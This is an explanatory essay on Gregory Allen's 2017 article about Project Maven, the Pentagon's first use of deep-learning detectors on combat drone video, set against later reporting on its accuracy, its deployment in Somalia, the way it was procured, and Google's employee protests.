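# Gregory Allen's 2017 article on Project Maven and the Pentagon's first use of deep learning in combat

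## The Pentagon in 2017 and what Allen's article says

In April 2017 the United States Department of Defense began Project Maven, a programme to apply machine learning to military intelligence, starting with drone video. By December analysts were using its software on live missions against the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that the United States and its allies were fighting in Iraq and Syria. On 21 December the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, published "Project Maven brings AI to the fight against ISIS" by Gregory C. Allen (2017), an article on how a small team had managed this. Allen considered the project a "frankly incredible success", but he also thought that it would soon have a hundred imitators and that the Pentagon was not ready for them.

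Allen was then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July 2017 he and a co-author had published a 132-page report on AI and national security, which Harvard's Belfer Center produced at the request of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It concluded that technologies such as autonomous robots could affect war and international relations as much as nuclear weapons had. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen told the journalist Tom Simonite (2017) in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*. He was therefore already convinced that armed forces would adopt AI when he wrote about Project Maven.

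In September 2019, Allen moved to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (Stevens, *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*, 2019), where he later became director of strategy and policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) hired him in April 2022 (CSIS, 2022), and he directed its Wadhwani Center for AI from its opening in April 2023 (CSIS, *Launch Event*, 2023). He announced his departure from CSIS in April 2026 in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He now runs Decision Tree Research, a research firm he founded, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

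### More video than people to watch it

The American military had bought drone cameras much faster than it could find people to watch the footage. By Allen's account, the Defense Department had spent tens of billions of dollars on drones and their sensors, and a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day. Full-motion video, the continuous footage from a drone's camera, was useful because analysts could rewind it. When a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, they could see who had planted it, where they had come from and where they went afterwards. But most of the analysts' work was counting cars, people or activities on a screen and typing the totals into a PowerPoint slide or an Excel spreadsheet. Thousands of people worked on drone video for the department, yet a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone collected.

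Allen described the gap more starkly in a companion article for CNN, *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS*, which CNAS listed on 30 December 2017 and FOX 13 reprinted. He wrote that the department had more than 11,000 drones and that nobody ever analysed 99 percent of the video they recorded. He gave no source for the figure. Much of the unanalysed video was presumably not worth watching, though someone had to look at it to find out. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), about 60 percent of the video recorded over the battlefield was "benign", shot while the aircraft flew to or from the place of interest, and cloud sometimes hid the ground altogether.

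Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who was in charge of Project Maven, told an intelligence conference in 2017 that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible. He told Government Executive that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane, administrative tasks that came with staring at video, and he wanted to free up that time.

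### Robert Work's memo

On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's second-ranking official, set up a team to deal with the problem. His short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), aimed to speed up the whole department's use of big data and machine learning, where Work saw only "tentative steps" so far, and to turn the data the department already held into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". The team's much narrower first job was to "augment or automate" the handling of video from small and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against ISIS.

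Work required the team to organise the labelling of data, develop or buy algorithms, find the computing power, and then, in 90-day sprints, build the results into "programs of record", meaning systems with an established place in the defence budget. Government Executive described the plan as three phases of 90 days each, but in Work's own wording the 90 days apply only to the last step. He set no level of accuracy that the software had to reach before the military used it in combat.

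The chain of command was unusually direct. Shanahan, a director in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence, ran the team, and the under secretary oversaw it. A steering group included members from the Joint Staff, the armed services and the department's lawyers. But the team reported straight to Work every month, and he wanted the first update by 1 May, five days after the memo's date.

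Work also planned to extend Maven beyond drone video. Once the first sprints had succeeded, the team was to prioritise putting similar technology into other areas of defence intelligence. It was also to consolidate the existing AI projects of the department's intelligence agencies and offices. Part of the expansion that Allen predicted in December was therefore already written policy in April, at least within intelligence.

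Shanahan had nearly 33 years in uniform. He had spent most of the first 15 as a weapons systems officer in the back seats of F-4 and F-15E combat jets, and had worked mainly in intelligence since. He did most of the public talking. Col. Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps led the team under him, but Allen's article gives little more than Cukor's name and rank. A fuller picture came only in 2026, with a book on the project by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. When she first met Cukor in mid-2024, after trying for almost a year to persuade him to talk, he had retired from the Marines and was working at the bank J.P. Morgan (Manson, 2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*). The University of Oxford's announcement of a talk by Manson, *Project Maven* (2026), describes him as driven by the deaths of American troops and the prospect of war with a China equipped with AI.

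Shanahan took over the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center around the start of 2019, as he told senators that March in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), and was leading it when Allen joined that September. This was too late to have influenced Allen's 2017 article, but it means that Allen's views on Project Maven since then are not those of a complete outsider.

### How software learns to find a car

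Work first wanted software for object detection, which means locating objects in an image and identifying what they are. For each frame of video, a detector produces a set of boxes, each with a name such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Running the detector on successive frames and linking the boxes that belong to the same car automatically produces the count that an analyst used to type into a spreadsheet. The software can make a false detection, by marking an object that isn't there or giving an object the wrong name. It can also miss an object. Operators can raise the score a box needs to appear on the screen, which generally reduces false detections but increases misses.

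The Maven team's detectors relied on deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn a task from examples, so nobody has to write rules for what a pickup truck looks like from 3,000 metres. A neural network is a long series of calculations. It takes in the brightness and colour of each pixel, each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable values called weights, and the network outputs boxes around the objects it detects. During training, a computer compares these boxes with boxes that people have drawn on the same image, measures the difference, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times across the whole collection of images.

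Those images, in which people have marked and named the objects, are the labelled data. A detector trained on them finds only the kinds of object that people labelled. It also tends to do worse on footage unlike its training footage, so, as Allen explains, the team needed examples from many altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions. In July 2017 Cukor said that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

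### Allen's argument

Allen begins with senior officials' long-standing complaint that American companies and universities led the world in AI while the American military did much of its work in a style that a veteran of the Second World War would recognise. He describes Project Maven as the Defense Department's first attempt to use commercial-quality deep learning in its own operations in a combat theatre, though the department had long funded AI research and had fielded semi-autonomous systems.

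Allen credits Maven's success partly to the choice of problem. Experts in industry and universities had advised the department to look for a narrow task with plenty of data, where human lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous, and analyzing drone video met those criteria. Allen does not expect the project to pay for itself through lower salaries, since analysts who no longer have to count cars will move on to harder work. He still judges that it has "more than justified" its cost of about $70 million, partly because later projects can reuse its computing infrastructure, but he gives no figure for the benefits. The closest thing to a public figure was Cukor's hope, expressed in July, that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

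Allen gives most of his praise to the Maven team's method. The six founding members were not experts in AI or even in computer science, and their first task was to find partners who were. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, an office for bringing in commercial technology, helped them. In an ordinary defence purchase, separate organisations write the requirements, develop the product and put it into service. This takes several years, and digital systems are often obsolete by the time they arrive. The Maven team instead labelled data, built computing clusters, developed algorithms and collected analysts' comments on early versions, all at the same time. Allen writes that only this approach could have produced something fit for the field within six months of the first funding.

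One project can't establish that. The team's first task was deliberately easy, it could start from techniques that the technology industry had already perfected on other images, and it had the deputy secretary's personal backing. Any of these advantages might explain the speed just as well as the working method does, and Allen doesn't compare the team with one that had the same advantages but bought its software the old way.

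Allen then discusses efforts to copy Maven. Analysts of satellite images were already working on their own version, and he expects others to follow, first for drone video outside the campaign against ISIS, then for radar, intercepted signals, documents and cyber operations. He worries that these projects will copy the AI but leave out what he considers the real cause of Maven's success, a small team with a practical goal, outside partners and constant contact with users. He adds that officers will need training and ideas about what the software is for, and cites an unnamed Pentagon strategist who said the technology is of limited use without them.

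The article ends with serious warnings. Counting cars is low-stakes, but the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. An adversary can reliably fool a computer-vision system by altering an image in ways no person would notice, or can tamper with the training data. Because the best research is commercial, academic and mostly free to read, the United States cannot expect the kind of monopoly it long had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Allen still thinks it is right to continue, given what Russia and China are doing.

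Allen attributes almost all of these dangers to Project Maven's successors. In his account, the project's narrow focus had helped it avoid the "wrenching" questions that later systems would raise. He makes the same argument in simpler language in the CNN article, where he says that the software has only "narrow intelligence", good for monitoring drone video and useless for anything else, and that the hard dilemmas are still to come. He adds that the project's partnership with leading AI research organisations might prove its most important legacy, because officials badly needed those researchers' advice on using AI ethically.

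### What the article leaves out

He names none of those partners in either article. The *Bulletin* article mentions Google twice, once to say that drone imagery looks rather like Google Earth and once to describe Eric Schmidt as the company's former chief executive. Less than three months later, the press reported that Google was a contractor on the project. Allen was not the only one to leave companies unnamed. Cukor spoke in July of a "significant data-labeling company" without saying which, though the Pentagon had been quite open about wanting commercial help. According to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*, Shanahan discussed the project with more than 300 people from industry and academia at a single event that October.

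Allen chose to cite Shanahan, Work, Schmidt, the head of the National Security Agency and the anonymous strategist, but no critic from outside the government or the technology industry. He reports "strong praise" from the software's users without quoting any of them. Manson's later reporting, as reviewed in Lawfare, includes special operators who found the software useless and disconnected it.

Allen also quotes Shanahan selectively. His article opens with the general's remark of November 2017 that Project Maven should be the "spark that kindles the flame front" of AI across the department. Nextgov's *Three-Star General Wants Artificial Intelligence in Every New Weapon System* (2017) reported that remark along with another, that the department should never again buy a weapons system "without artificial intelligence baked into it". In May, Shanahan had listed targeting among the uses he foresaw,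 though Cukor said in July that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". The *Bulletin* article explains that drone footage can bear on decisions to attack, but does not mention that the project's own director had already spoken publicly about using AI for targeting.

Allen says only that the software was running somewhere in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) gives "an undisclosed location" in the region, but it identifies the users as analysts of US Special Operations Command and the aircraft as the small ScanEagle. The team planned to reach the Reaper by the following summer. Allen lists the ScanEagle alongside the much larger Gray Eagle and Reaper as the project's subject matter, which could easily give readers the impression that the software was already in use on all three.

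The most important omission from Allen's article is any measure of how often the software was wrong. Shanahan had warned in November that it would not be perfect when first deployed. According to the same Government Executive story, it was about 60 percent correct after a few days in the field and around 80 percent after just over a week. Allen may not have had those numbers in time. ExecutiveGov noted that the story first appeared on a Thursday, possibly the same Thursday, 21 December 2017, that the *Bulletin* published his article.

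## How the first system was built, and whether it worked

Allen describes the engineering briefly and reports few problems. In his account, people labelled images, computers trained on them, analysts pointed out mistakes, and the software was ready for combat within six months. Military insiders and Katrina Manson have since described trouble at every step, starting with the video.

### Video and labels

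Nearly all the drone footage available to the Maven team came from the campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Government Executive reported in May 2017 that this campaign accounted for about 95 percent of the video from American drones and aircraft.

Sources disagree on how much of the archive the team could use. According to a December 2017 Government Executive story, the team trained its software on thousands of hours of old battlefield video from the Middle East. But Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, in 2026 that several years of old footage turned out to be unusable because it was sitting in cupboards and wouldn't work with current systems. She credits the team with getting permission from different military groups to collect new video.

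Moving that video was slow manual work. Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and Gen. Richard Clarke, then commander of US Special Operations Command, describe the process in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The team bought hard drives and mailed them to units in the field, asking them to fill the drives with their richest material. The drives then went to Tampa, Florida, where staff copied the files, picked out the useful ones, moved them to another system for labelling and copied them onto portable drives for the laboratory. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time. The detectors never trained on the kinds of footage that units didn't think to send.

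By December 2017, Allen writes, people had individually labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. He doesn't discuss how good the labels were. Manson told The Wire China that the team first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success. Bad labels can train a network to make mistakes. If someone labels a van as a truck, training shifts the weights towards the wrong answer, and if someone overlooks a car, the network is trained to treat that car as background.

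Training a network to find cars can take a million images because the same car can look very different from one image to the next. From directly overhead it is a plain rectangle, while from a low angle it has windows, wheels and a shadow. From a greater height, or through a worse camera, it shrinks to a smudge of a few pixels. A person can tell these are the same car, but the network receives very different sets of numbers and needs examples of each. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers distinguish five altitudes, five viewing angles and four levels of image quality. That makes 100 combinations for each class of object, or 3,800 across the 38 classes. Spread evenly, 150,000 images come to about 40 for each combination, and a million to about 260. Terrain, light and crowding multiply the combinations further. Neighbouring frames from one video are also almost identical, so a thousand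 of them may be little more useful than one.

### Training, and two ways to sabotage it

Training requires an enormous number of small multiplications, most of which don't depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while a graphics processor, originally built to calculate all the pixels of a computer game at once, does thousands. The Pentagon had spent years and billions of dollars moving its computing to the cloud, but Allen writes that it had designed none of this with AI in mind, so the Maven team built its own clusters of graphics processors. A shortage of computing power limits how often engineers can retrain a detector after a complaint, though it doesn't in itself make the detector less accurate.

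Allen warns of two attacks on systems like this, though he gives no example of either against Project Maven. In the first, an attacker "poisons" the training data. Someone with access to the labels could mark every truck with a white stripe on its roof as background. The detector would still find other trucks and so do well in tests, but an enemy who painted a white stripe on a truck's roof could drive past undetected. The Maven team's process gave attackers many opportunities to do this, because hard drives were sent by post and several groups labelled the data, but the insiders who describe the process complain only that it was slow.

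In the second attack, someone alters an image so slightly that no person would notice. An attacker who has a copy of the network, or of a similar one, can reverse the training procedure by keeping the weights fixed and shifting each pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. Together, these changes can sharply lower the network's confidence score for a truck. This is harder to do to a drone's video than to a stored photograph. Unless ISIS broke into the video link, it would have had to put the pattern in the scene, perhaps on a tarpaulin, and make it work from different distances and angles.

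In the early deployments that Shanahan and Manson describe, no enemy was needed to fool the software. Unfamiliar scenery was enough.

### One deployment or two?

Allen writes that the software was first used in the fight against ISIS, and in his CNN article he specifies the Middle East. Manson says it was first used in Somalia, in East Africa. She told Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the team took its first algorithms to Baledogle, an airbase that American special operations forces used. Those forces' main enemy in Somalia was al-Shabaab, not ISIS.

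These may well be the same deployment, since both accounts involve special operations forces in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, presents Somalia as the place where the team met Work's deadline of the end of 2017, the achievement that Allen celebrates. Shanahan's description also fits Somalia. He told Government Executive that the location had more scrub, fewer buildings and more animals running around than some of the training videos. If the site was Somalia, the magazine's "undisclosed location in the Middle East" was wrong, and Allen had both the region and the main enemy wrong.

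But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, cites Manson as reporting that the military introduced the software in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 as well as in Somalia. If so, Allen's satisfied users and Manson's annoyed ones could have been different people. Shabibi also writes that the first models trained on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, which is hard to reconcile with the account that the detector struggled because its training video came from the Middle East. Perhaps the team retrained it on Somali video after arriving. The published accounts don't settle these questions, though the deployment that met the deadline seems more likely to have been in Somalia.

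Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because one of its members knew a commander. Allen had praised the choice of a task where failure would not be disastrous. The choice of country followed a similar logic, but a failure in Somalia would embarrass the Pentagon less without necessarily doing less harm to Somalis.

### Flickering boxes

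The software ran on the computers that received the drone's video, not on the drone itself. These were old systems, and installing anything on them required many security checks. According to the Department of Defense, Cukor described an algorithm in July 2017 as about 75 lines of code inside a much larger container of software and hardware. Much of the early trouble came from the container. Shanahan said in December that the team had connected its detector to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that put each detected object on a map. The Modern War Institute article is less positive. It says that the software could display its boxes on a map, but that attaching locations to objects so that analysts could track them, as they had hoped, was "not possible in the startup phase".

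Manson told Hendrix that the marks on the screen also flickered because the software processed each frame of video separately, so it might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. It also marked far too much. According to The Economist's review of her book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and the next year in Afghanistan they misidentified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

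Flicker can be bad even with a detector that sounds fairly good. In an invented example, a car stays in view for one second, the camera records 30 frames, and the detector finds the car in 70 percent of them. The box then appears in about 21 frames and is missing from nine. If detection in each frame were independent of the others, the box would switch on or off about 12 times in that second. With 20 parked cars in view, the number of boxes would mostly vary between 10 and 18 and would almost never reach 20, which is a problem for software meant to count cars.

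Engineers can steady the display by showing a box only when the detector has found the car in most of the last 15 frames. In the invented case, the box would then be on the screen about 95 percent of the time, after a delay of less than half a second. This works less well on real video because frames are not independent. The detector may lose a car under a tree for several seconds, or mistake a rock for a building in every frame. Averaging over frames removes random flicker but not these mistakes.

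The analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using the software. Special operators disconnected it, and "[i]t may as well have been in a closet", as Kraus quotes Manson. This cut off the user feedback that Allen credited with keeping the developers on course. In response, the Maven team sent someone who understood drone video analysis to work among the analysts, effectively as free labour. This specialist persuaded them to try the software again and to adjust how it marked objects. For example, a solid blob might hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder, possibly a weapon, while an empty box would leave it visible.

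Then, during a live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom no one watching had noticed. Manson told Hendrix that even the person who was supposed to be selling the project had thought it would never work. The detection was a real success and may have saved the lives of soldiers on the ground, but it doesn't show how often the software had raised false alarms before.

### What "80 percent correct" could mean

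Government Executive reported in December 2017 that the algorithm's accuracy had risen from 60 to 80 percent. The rise came with six updates in about eight days. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80 percent figure, but it took the number from Defense One, a sister site of Government Executive, so the figure is not a second measurement.

Later sources give lower numbers. The Modern War Institute article puts the accuracy of early detections at around 50 percent, with many false detections and difficulty telling men, women and children apart. This deserves some weight because Clarke supported the project and had no obvious reason to make it look worse. Kraus reports from Manson's book that detections were still wrong more than half the time after the success in the bushes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise*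 (2026), which summarises an Intercept article that cites the book, puts the accuracy of the first models in unfamiliar terrain at less than 30 percent, and at times less than 10 percent. It does not say that those figures come from Somalia.

None of these sources specifies exactly what it is counting, and different measures can give very different results. For example, a detector that passes over 100 cars might find 80 of them and also put 100 boxes on rocks, trees and clouds. An official could truthfully say that it found 80 percent of the cars, and an operator that 56 percent of its boxes were wrong. Shanahan's number and Manson's may therefore both be right, although the simpler explanation is that the software did well after a week of adjustment to one place and badly elsewhere.

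Of 100 alerts from this imaginary detector, about 44 are real. If each takes ten seconds to check, an analyst can get through all of them in about 17 minutes, which is well worth the time for video that nobody would otherwise have watched. But the alerts are a nuisance to someone already watching the screen, who would have seen most of the 44 cars anyway and has to put up with 56 false alarms to find the few they missed. Allen's case for Project Maven rests mainly on the huge backlog of unwatched video. The operators in Somalia were watching live video, where a detector with many false alarms helps least.

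The Pentagon has not helped outsiders work out which numbers to believe. The Intercept reported in 2019 that it had requested documents about Google's part in the project, and that the department had found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. Neither the list of 38 classes nor the rate of false detections was public.

Even a precise figure would apply only where it was measured. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle rather than dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent until companies retrained the algorithms on new images. Both drops came years after the first deployment, with better software. They suggest that the jump from 60 to 80 percent in December 2017 came largely from fitting the detector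 to local scenery, and that the team would have to repeat the work in every new country.

### Better than a person?

Manson says the Maven team found it hard to compare the software's accuracy with that of human analysts, partly because nobody had measured how accurate the analysts were. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair to the software, because it could search far more ground than any person and leave the checking to people.

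*Point, click, destroy* gives one comparison from the book, without a date. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, just before a drone strike. When the team tested Maven on the same video, the software detected the man in less than a second. In a strike, a difference that large could decide whether the man lives. But this is a single clip, and it is memorable because the analyst was slow. A fair test would also include clips in which the analyst spotted people quickly and the software missed them.

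CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, co-written by Allen, cites a more systematic comparison from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the later platform that combines many data feeds on one map, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison doesn't show whether the 2017 detector was better than an analyst at spotting a truck, because it tested a whole way of organising work and reflected two decades of other improvements.

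Any such score also can't show who is in a vehicle that the software detects. In October 2019, during the raid on the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. An accuracy test would still count the detection as correct, because the object was a vehicle.

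### Allen's verdict

Allen called Project Maven a "frankly incredible success", and it did move quickly. Six months after receiving its first money, a team with no background in AI had deep learning running on live drone video in a combat zone, and none of the later accounts disputes this. But Allen also claimed that the result was a "high-quality, field-ready capability" and "game-changing". The evidence from Somalia clearly contradicts this, and even the first users whom Clarke and Shultz describe, teams from a naval special warfare group, were "not immediately impressed", though they saw potential.

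The "strong praise" Allen reports from users may have been genuine, but he quotes none of them, so there is no way to tell. He was writing less than three weeks after they received the software. They could have liked the idea, or how quickly the team responded, with almost daily updates, before they had much experience with the false detections. Allen may also have heard about their reactions from officials with an interest in the project.

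The failure in Somalia supports Allen's argument about method better than his own account of success does. Among other things, he wanted imitators to copy the project's regular contact with users. Operators in Somalia had rejected the software when it simply arrived on their computers, and they returned to it only after someone worked beside them. In 2018 its use spread to more than 60 sites, according to Kraus, although many potential users remained reluctant. Manson told Hendrix that the software was still "extremely shonky for years after that".

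## How the Pentagon bought the technology, and the Google protests

Allen wanted other offices to copy the Maven team's method, which included regular contact with users. He believed that no one at the Pentagon had previously "had a clue" about buying AI or putting it to use, and that the team had found out how. His case for running a software project as a technology company would has held up fairly well, but within three months events had begun to contradict his claim that the team had also won over the technology industry.

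### An unusual way to buy software

Ordinary defence procurement, in which one office finishes its stage before the next begins, is especially awkward for software that detects objects in video. Officials would have to set the required accuracy before anyone had labelled any video. By the time analysts saw the software mark a tree as a person, the office that could have fixed the error would have moved on to other work. The Maven team ran all the stages at once, so a complaint could lead to new labels and retrained software within days.

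The Pentagon's budgeting for software causes further trouble, which Allen doesn't discuss. Sankar and Hart, who both work for the software company Palantir, explain in their book *Mobilize* that the department paid for software as it did for hardware, with a large sum for development and very little for upkeep. That suits hardware such as trucks better than detection software, which needs retraining in every new country. Cukor told Congress that Maven would keep changing and would cost about the same throughout its life. He bought the software through broad agency announcements, a flexible form of contracting that counts the work as research and development, so the team could keep altering a product that people were already using.

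This raised the question of who owned the result, since the government usually expects to own what it pays researchers to invent. Cukor let companies keep their platforms and the weights of their networks, while the government kept its data and the rights to whatever the companies configured specially for Maven. Sankar and Hart, who work for a company that kept its platform, unsurprisingly think he was right. They reasonably argue that firms that had already spent billions on a product would have had little reason to hand it over. But a customer that doesn't own the weights may lose its detector if the supplier withdraws.

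The six founders lacked expertise in AI but could pay others for it. Before Robert Work signed his memo, a colleague of Cukor's had gone to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, according to Kraus. The model only put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, but the demonstration impressed Work.

Larger companies were harder to persuade. Allen writes that they had been wary of national security work since Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and the election of Donald Trump. Many AI experts who did want to help had given up because defence contracts were so slow and painful. The Maven team still attracted "some of the top talent in the AI field", with help from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. Allen calls finding a way to engage the industry "itself a remarkable achievement".

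Allen's figure of about $70 million is accurate for the first year. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, gives the same sum for 2017, when the Pentagon's whole budget was about $600 billion, so Maven took roughly one dollar in every 8,600. The Pentagon added another $100 million in April 2018, and for fiscal 2027 it requested more than $1.5 billion to give more of its people access to the Maven Smart System, according to DefenseScoop (2026). When Allen judged that the project had already justified its cost, the Pentagon had spent only a small part of the eventual total.

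### Broken policies and a favoured company

Manson told Hendrix that Cukor would tell his team, "If it breaks the law, don't do it." He minded much less if something broke the department's own policies. Manson says team members cut corners wherever they could when trying to get software past security safeguards and internal checks. Allen attributes the six-month schedule to how the team organised its work, but some of the speed evidently came from bending rules. An office that copied the team's methods but obeyed every policy would probably be slower. It might also be safer, since security checks help prevent the kind of tampering Allen warns about.

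The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) is more favorable to the team. The inspectors found that the team had supervised its contractors properly, with weekly meetings and regular checks on the algorithms, but had never formally documented how it did this. That is a serious gap for Allen's argument, because he wanted a hundred imitators to learn from Maven, and more than four years later few of the lessons had been shared outside the team. The team produced a guide to its purchasing methods during the evaluation. The Pentagon's acquisition office replied that its newer rules for buying software already matched many of Maven's practices, so the approach may have spread without much direct copying.

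The most persistent accusation against Cukor was that he favoured Palantir. He had known the company since 2009, and he called it after Google decided to leave the project. Palantir then spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies, some of which dropped out. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights and probably always expected it to win. She also said that he strongly denies any favouritism and that, as far as she knows, nobody ever upheld the complaints. The contract mattered to Palantir because, according to Manson, its business with the Pentagon had been coming to an end before Maven hired it.

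Sankar and Hart describe more than two years of investigations, which they consider baseless. One anonymous letter claimed that Cukor kept bags of government money at home and was illegally hiding a foreign family in his basement. A naval investigator visited and found a small house and some old cars. Sankar and Hart also treat the inspector general's 2022 report as clearing Cukor's name. The report can't settle the question of favouritism, because the inspectors examined how the team monitored four contracts and a cooperative agreement, all dating from September 2018 to February 2020, and not how it chose the winners. Palantir also isn't among the recipients they list. An earlier inspector general's report on Maven, from November 2019, is classified.

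The hand-offs that Allen disliked returned when the project needed permanent owners. By 2022 the Pentagon was dividing Maven up, with parts going to the new Chief Digital and AI Office. The Maven team could retrain a detector in days, but the move depended on funding from Congress. Congress then failed to pass a full budget on time, and a stopgap law held spending at the previous level and blocked money for the move. In *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, Demarest (2022) quotes the office's deputy chief, Margaret Palmieri, calling this the one thing that had prevented the whole transition.

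### Google's secret subcontract

Cukor had wanted Google from the start. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor first tried DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's two leading AI laboratories, without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers, was more receptive. It won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. Google was therefore already a partner when Allen's article, three months later, praised the project's partnerships without naming any partners.

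The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) made the terms of the deal public. In the emails, Aileen Black, who worked in Google's defence sales team, described a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". She put the total at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months, and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. Google also hoped to win a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Black called the Pentagon's help in speeding up Google's security certification "priceless".

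Black's colleagues worried about the publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the story would be "red meat to the media". Black thought it would leak eventually and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never did. Black also wrote that the Pentagon "will not say anything about Google without our approval".

If she described the agreement correctly, officials could not have told Allen about Google. It is not known whether he found out some other way. Either way, the achievement he admired was more fragile than he suggested, because the Maven team had won over Google's salespeople and managers on condition of silence, and many of the company's engineers did not yet know about its involvement.

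Google probably didn't build the detector that the military fielded in December 2017. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base on 27 October and met Air Force analysts who were to be the "primary testers starting June 2018", six months after the deployment that Allen celebrates. This is only an inference from the dates, since other users could have received Google's work earlier. Kraus writes that the company's algorithms later supported Maven in Afghanistan, until the contract ended in 2019.

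### Allen in the first news stories

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract on 6 March 2018, and both used Allen to explain Project Maven. In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, Conger and Cameron cite him on the flood of video and quote his line that nobody in the department had a clue. They also write that the department found experts through the "Defense Information Unit Experimental", which was actually called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. Allen had made the same mistake in the *Bulletin*, so the reporters very likely took the name from him.

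In The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), Allen talked mainly about how the team worked with its users. "They were proud of how fast the development went," he said, and also proud of the quality. He seems to have heard the story from the developers, which would help explain why his article contains so few complaints.

The Intercept used Allen's account of how cleverly the Pentagon had bought the technology as background for a story about killing. Its headline called Maven a drone strike targeting project, and the story said that analysts had used the software for strikes against ISIS. Allen had written only that the software supported "real drone missions", and had presented counting cars as the low-stakes alternative to harder uses.

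Conger and Cameron quote Eric Schmidt as saying in autumn 2017 that people in the tech industry feared the military would use their products "to kill people incorrectly". Allen cites Schmidt on the importance of American leadership in AI but does not cite this remark.

### "The business of war"

Google's employees had started arguing about Maven about a week before the press reported on it, after someone shared information on an internal mailing list. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute, and many of her colleagues feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought that if the company could do such work without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

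In April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). They argued that Google "should not be in the business of war", and that the contract endangered the company's reputation and contradicted its values. They wanted Google to cancel it and give up "warfare technology" altogether. This demand didn't depend on how accurate Maven's detector was or whether a person checked its results. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, which also asked Google not to use the personal data it collects for military purposes. Nearly a dozen employees resigned, according to The Intercept (2018).

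Google replied that it was supplying open-source software to recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Google's share was $15 million, with hopes of far more.

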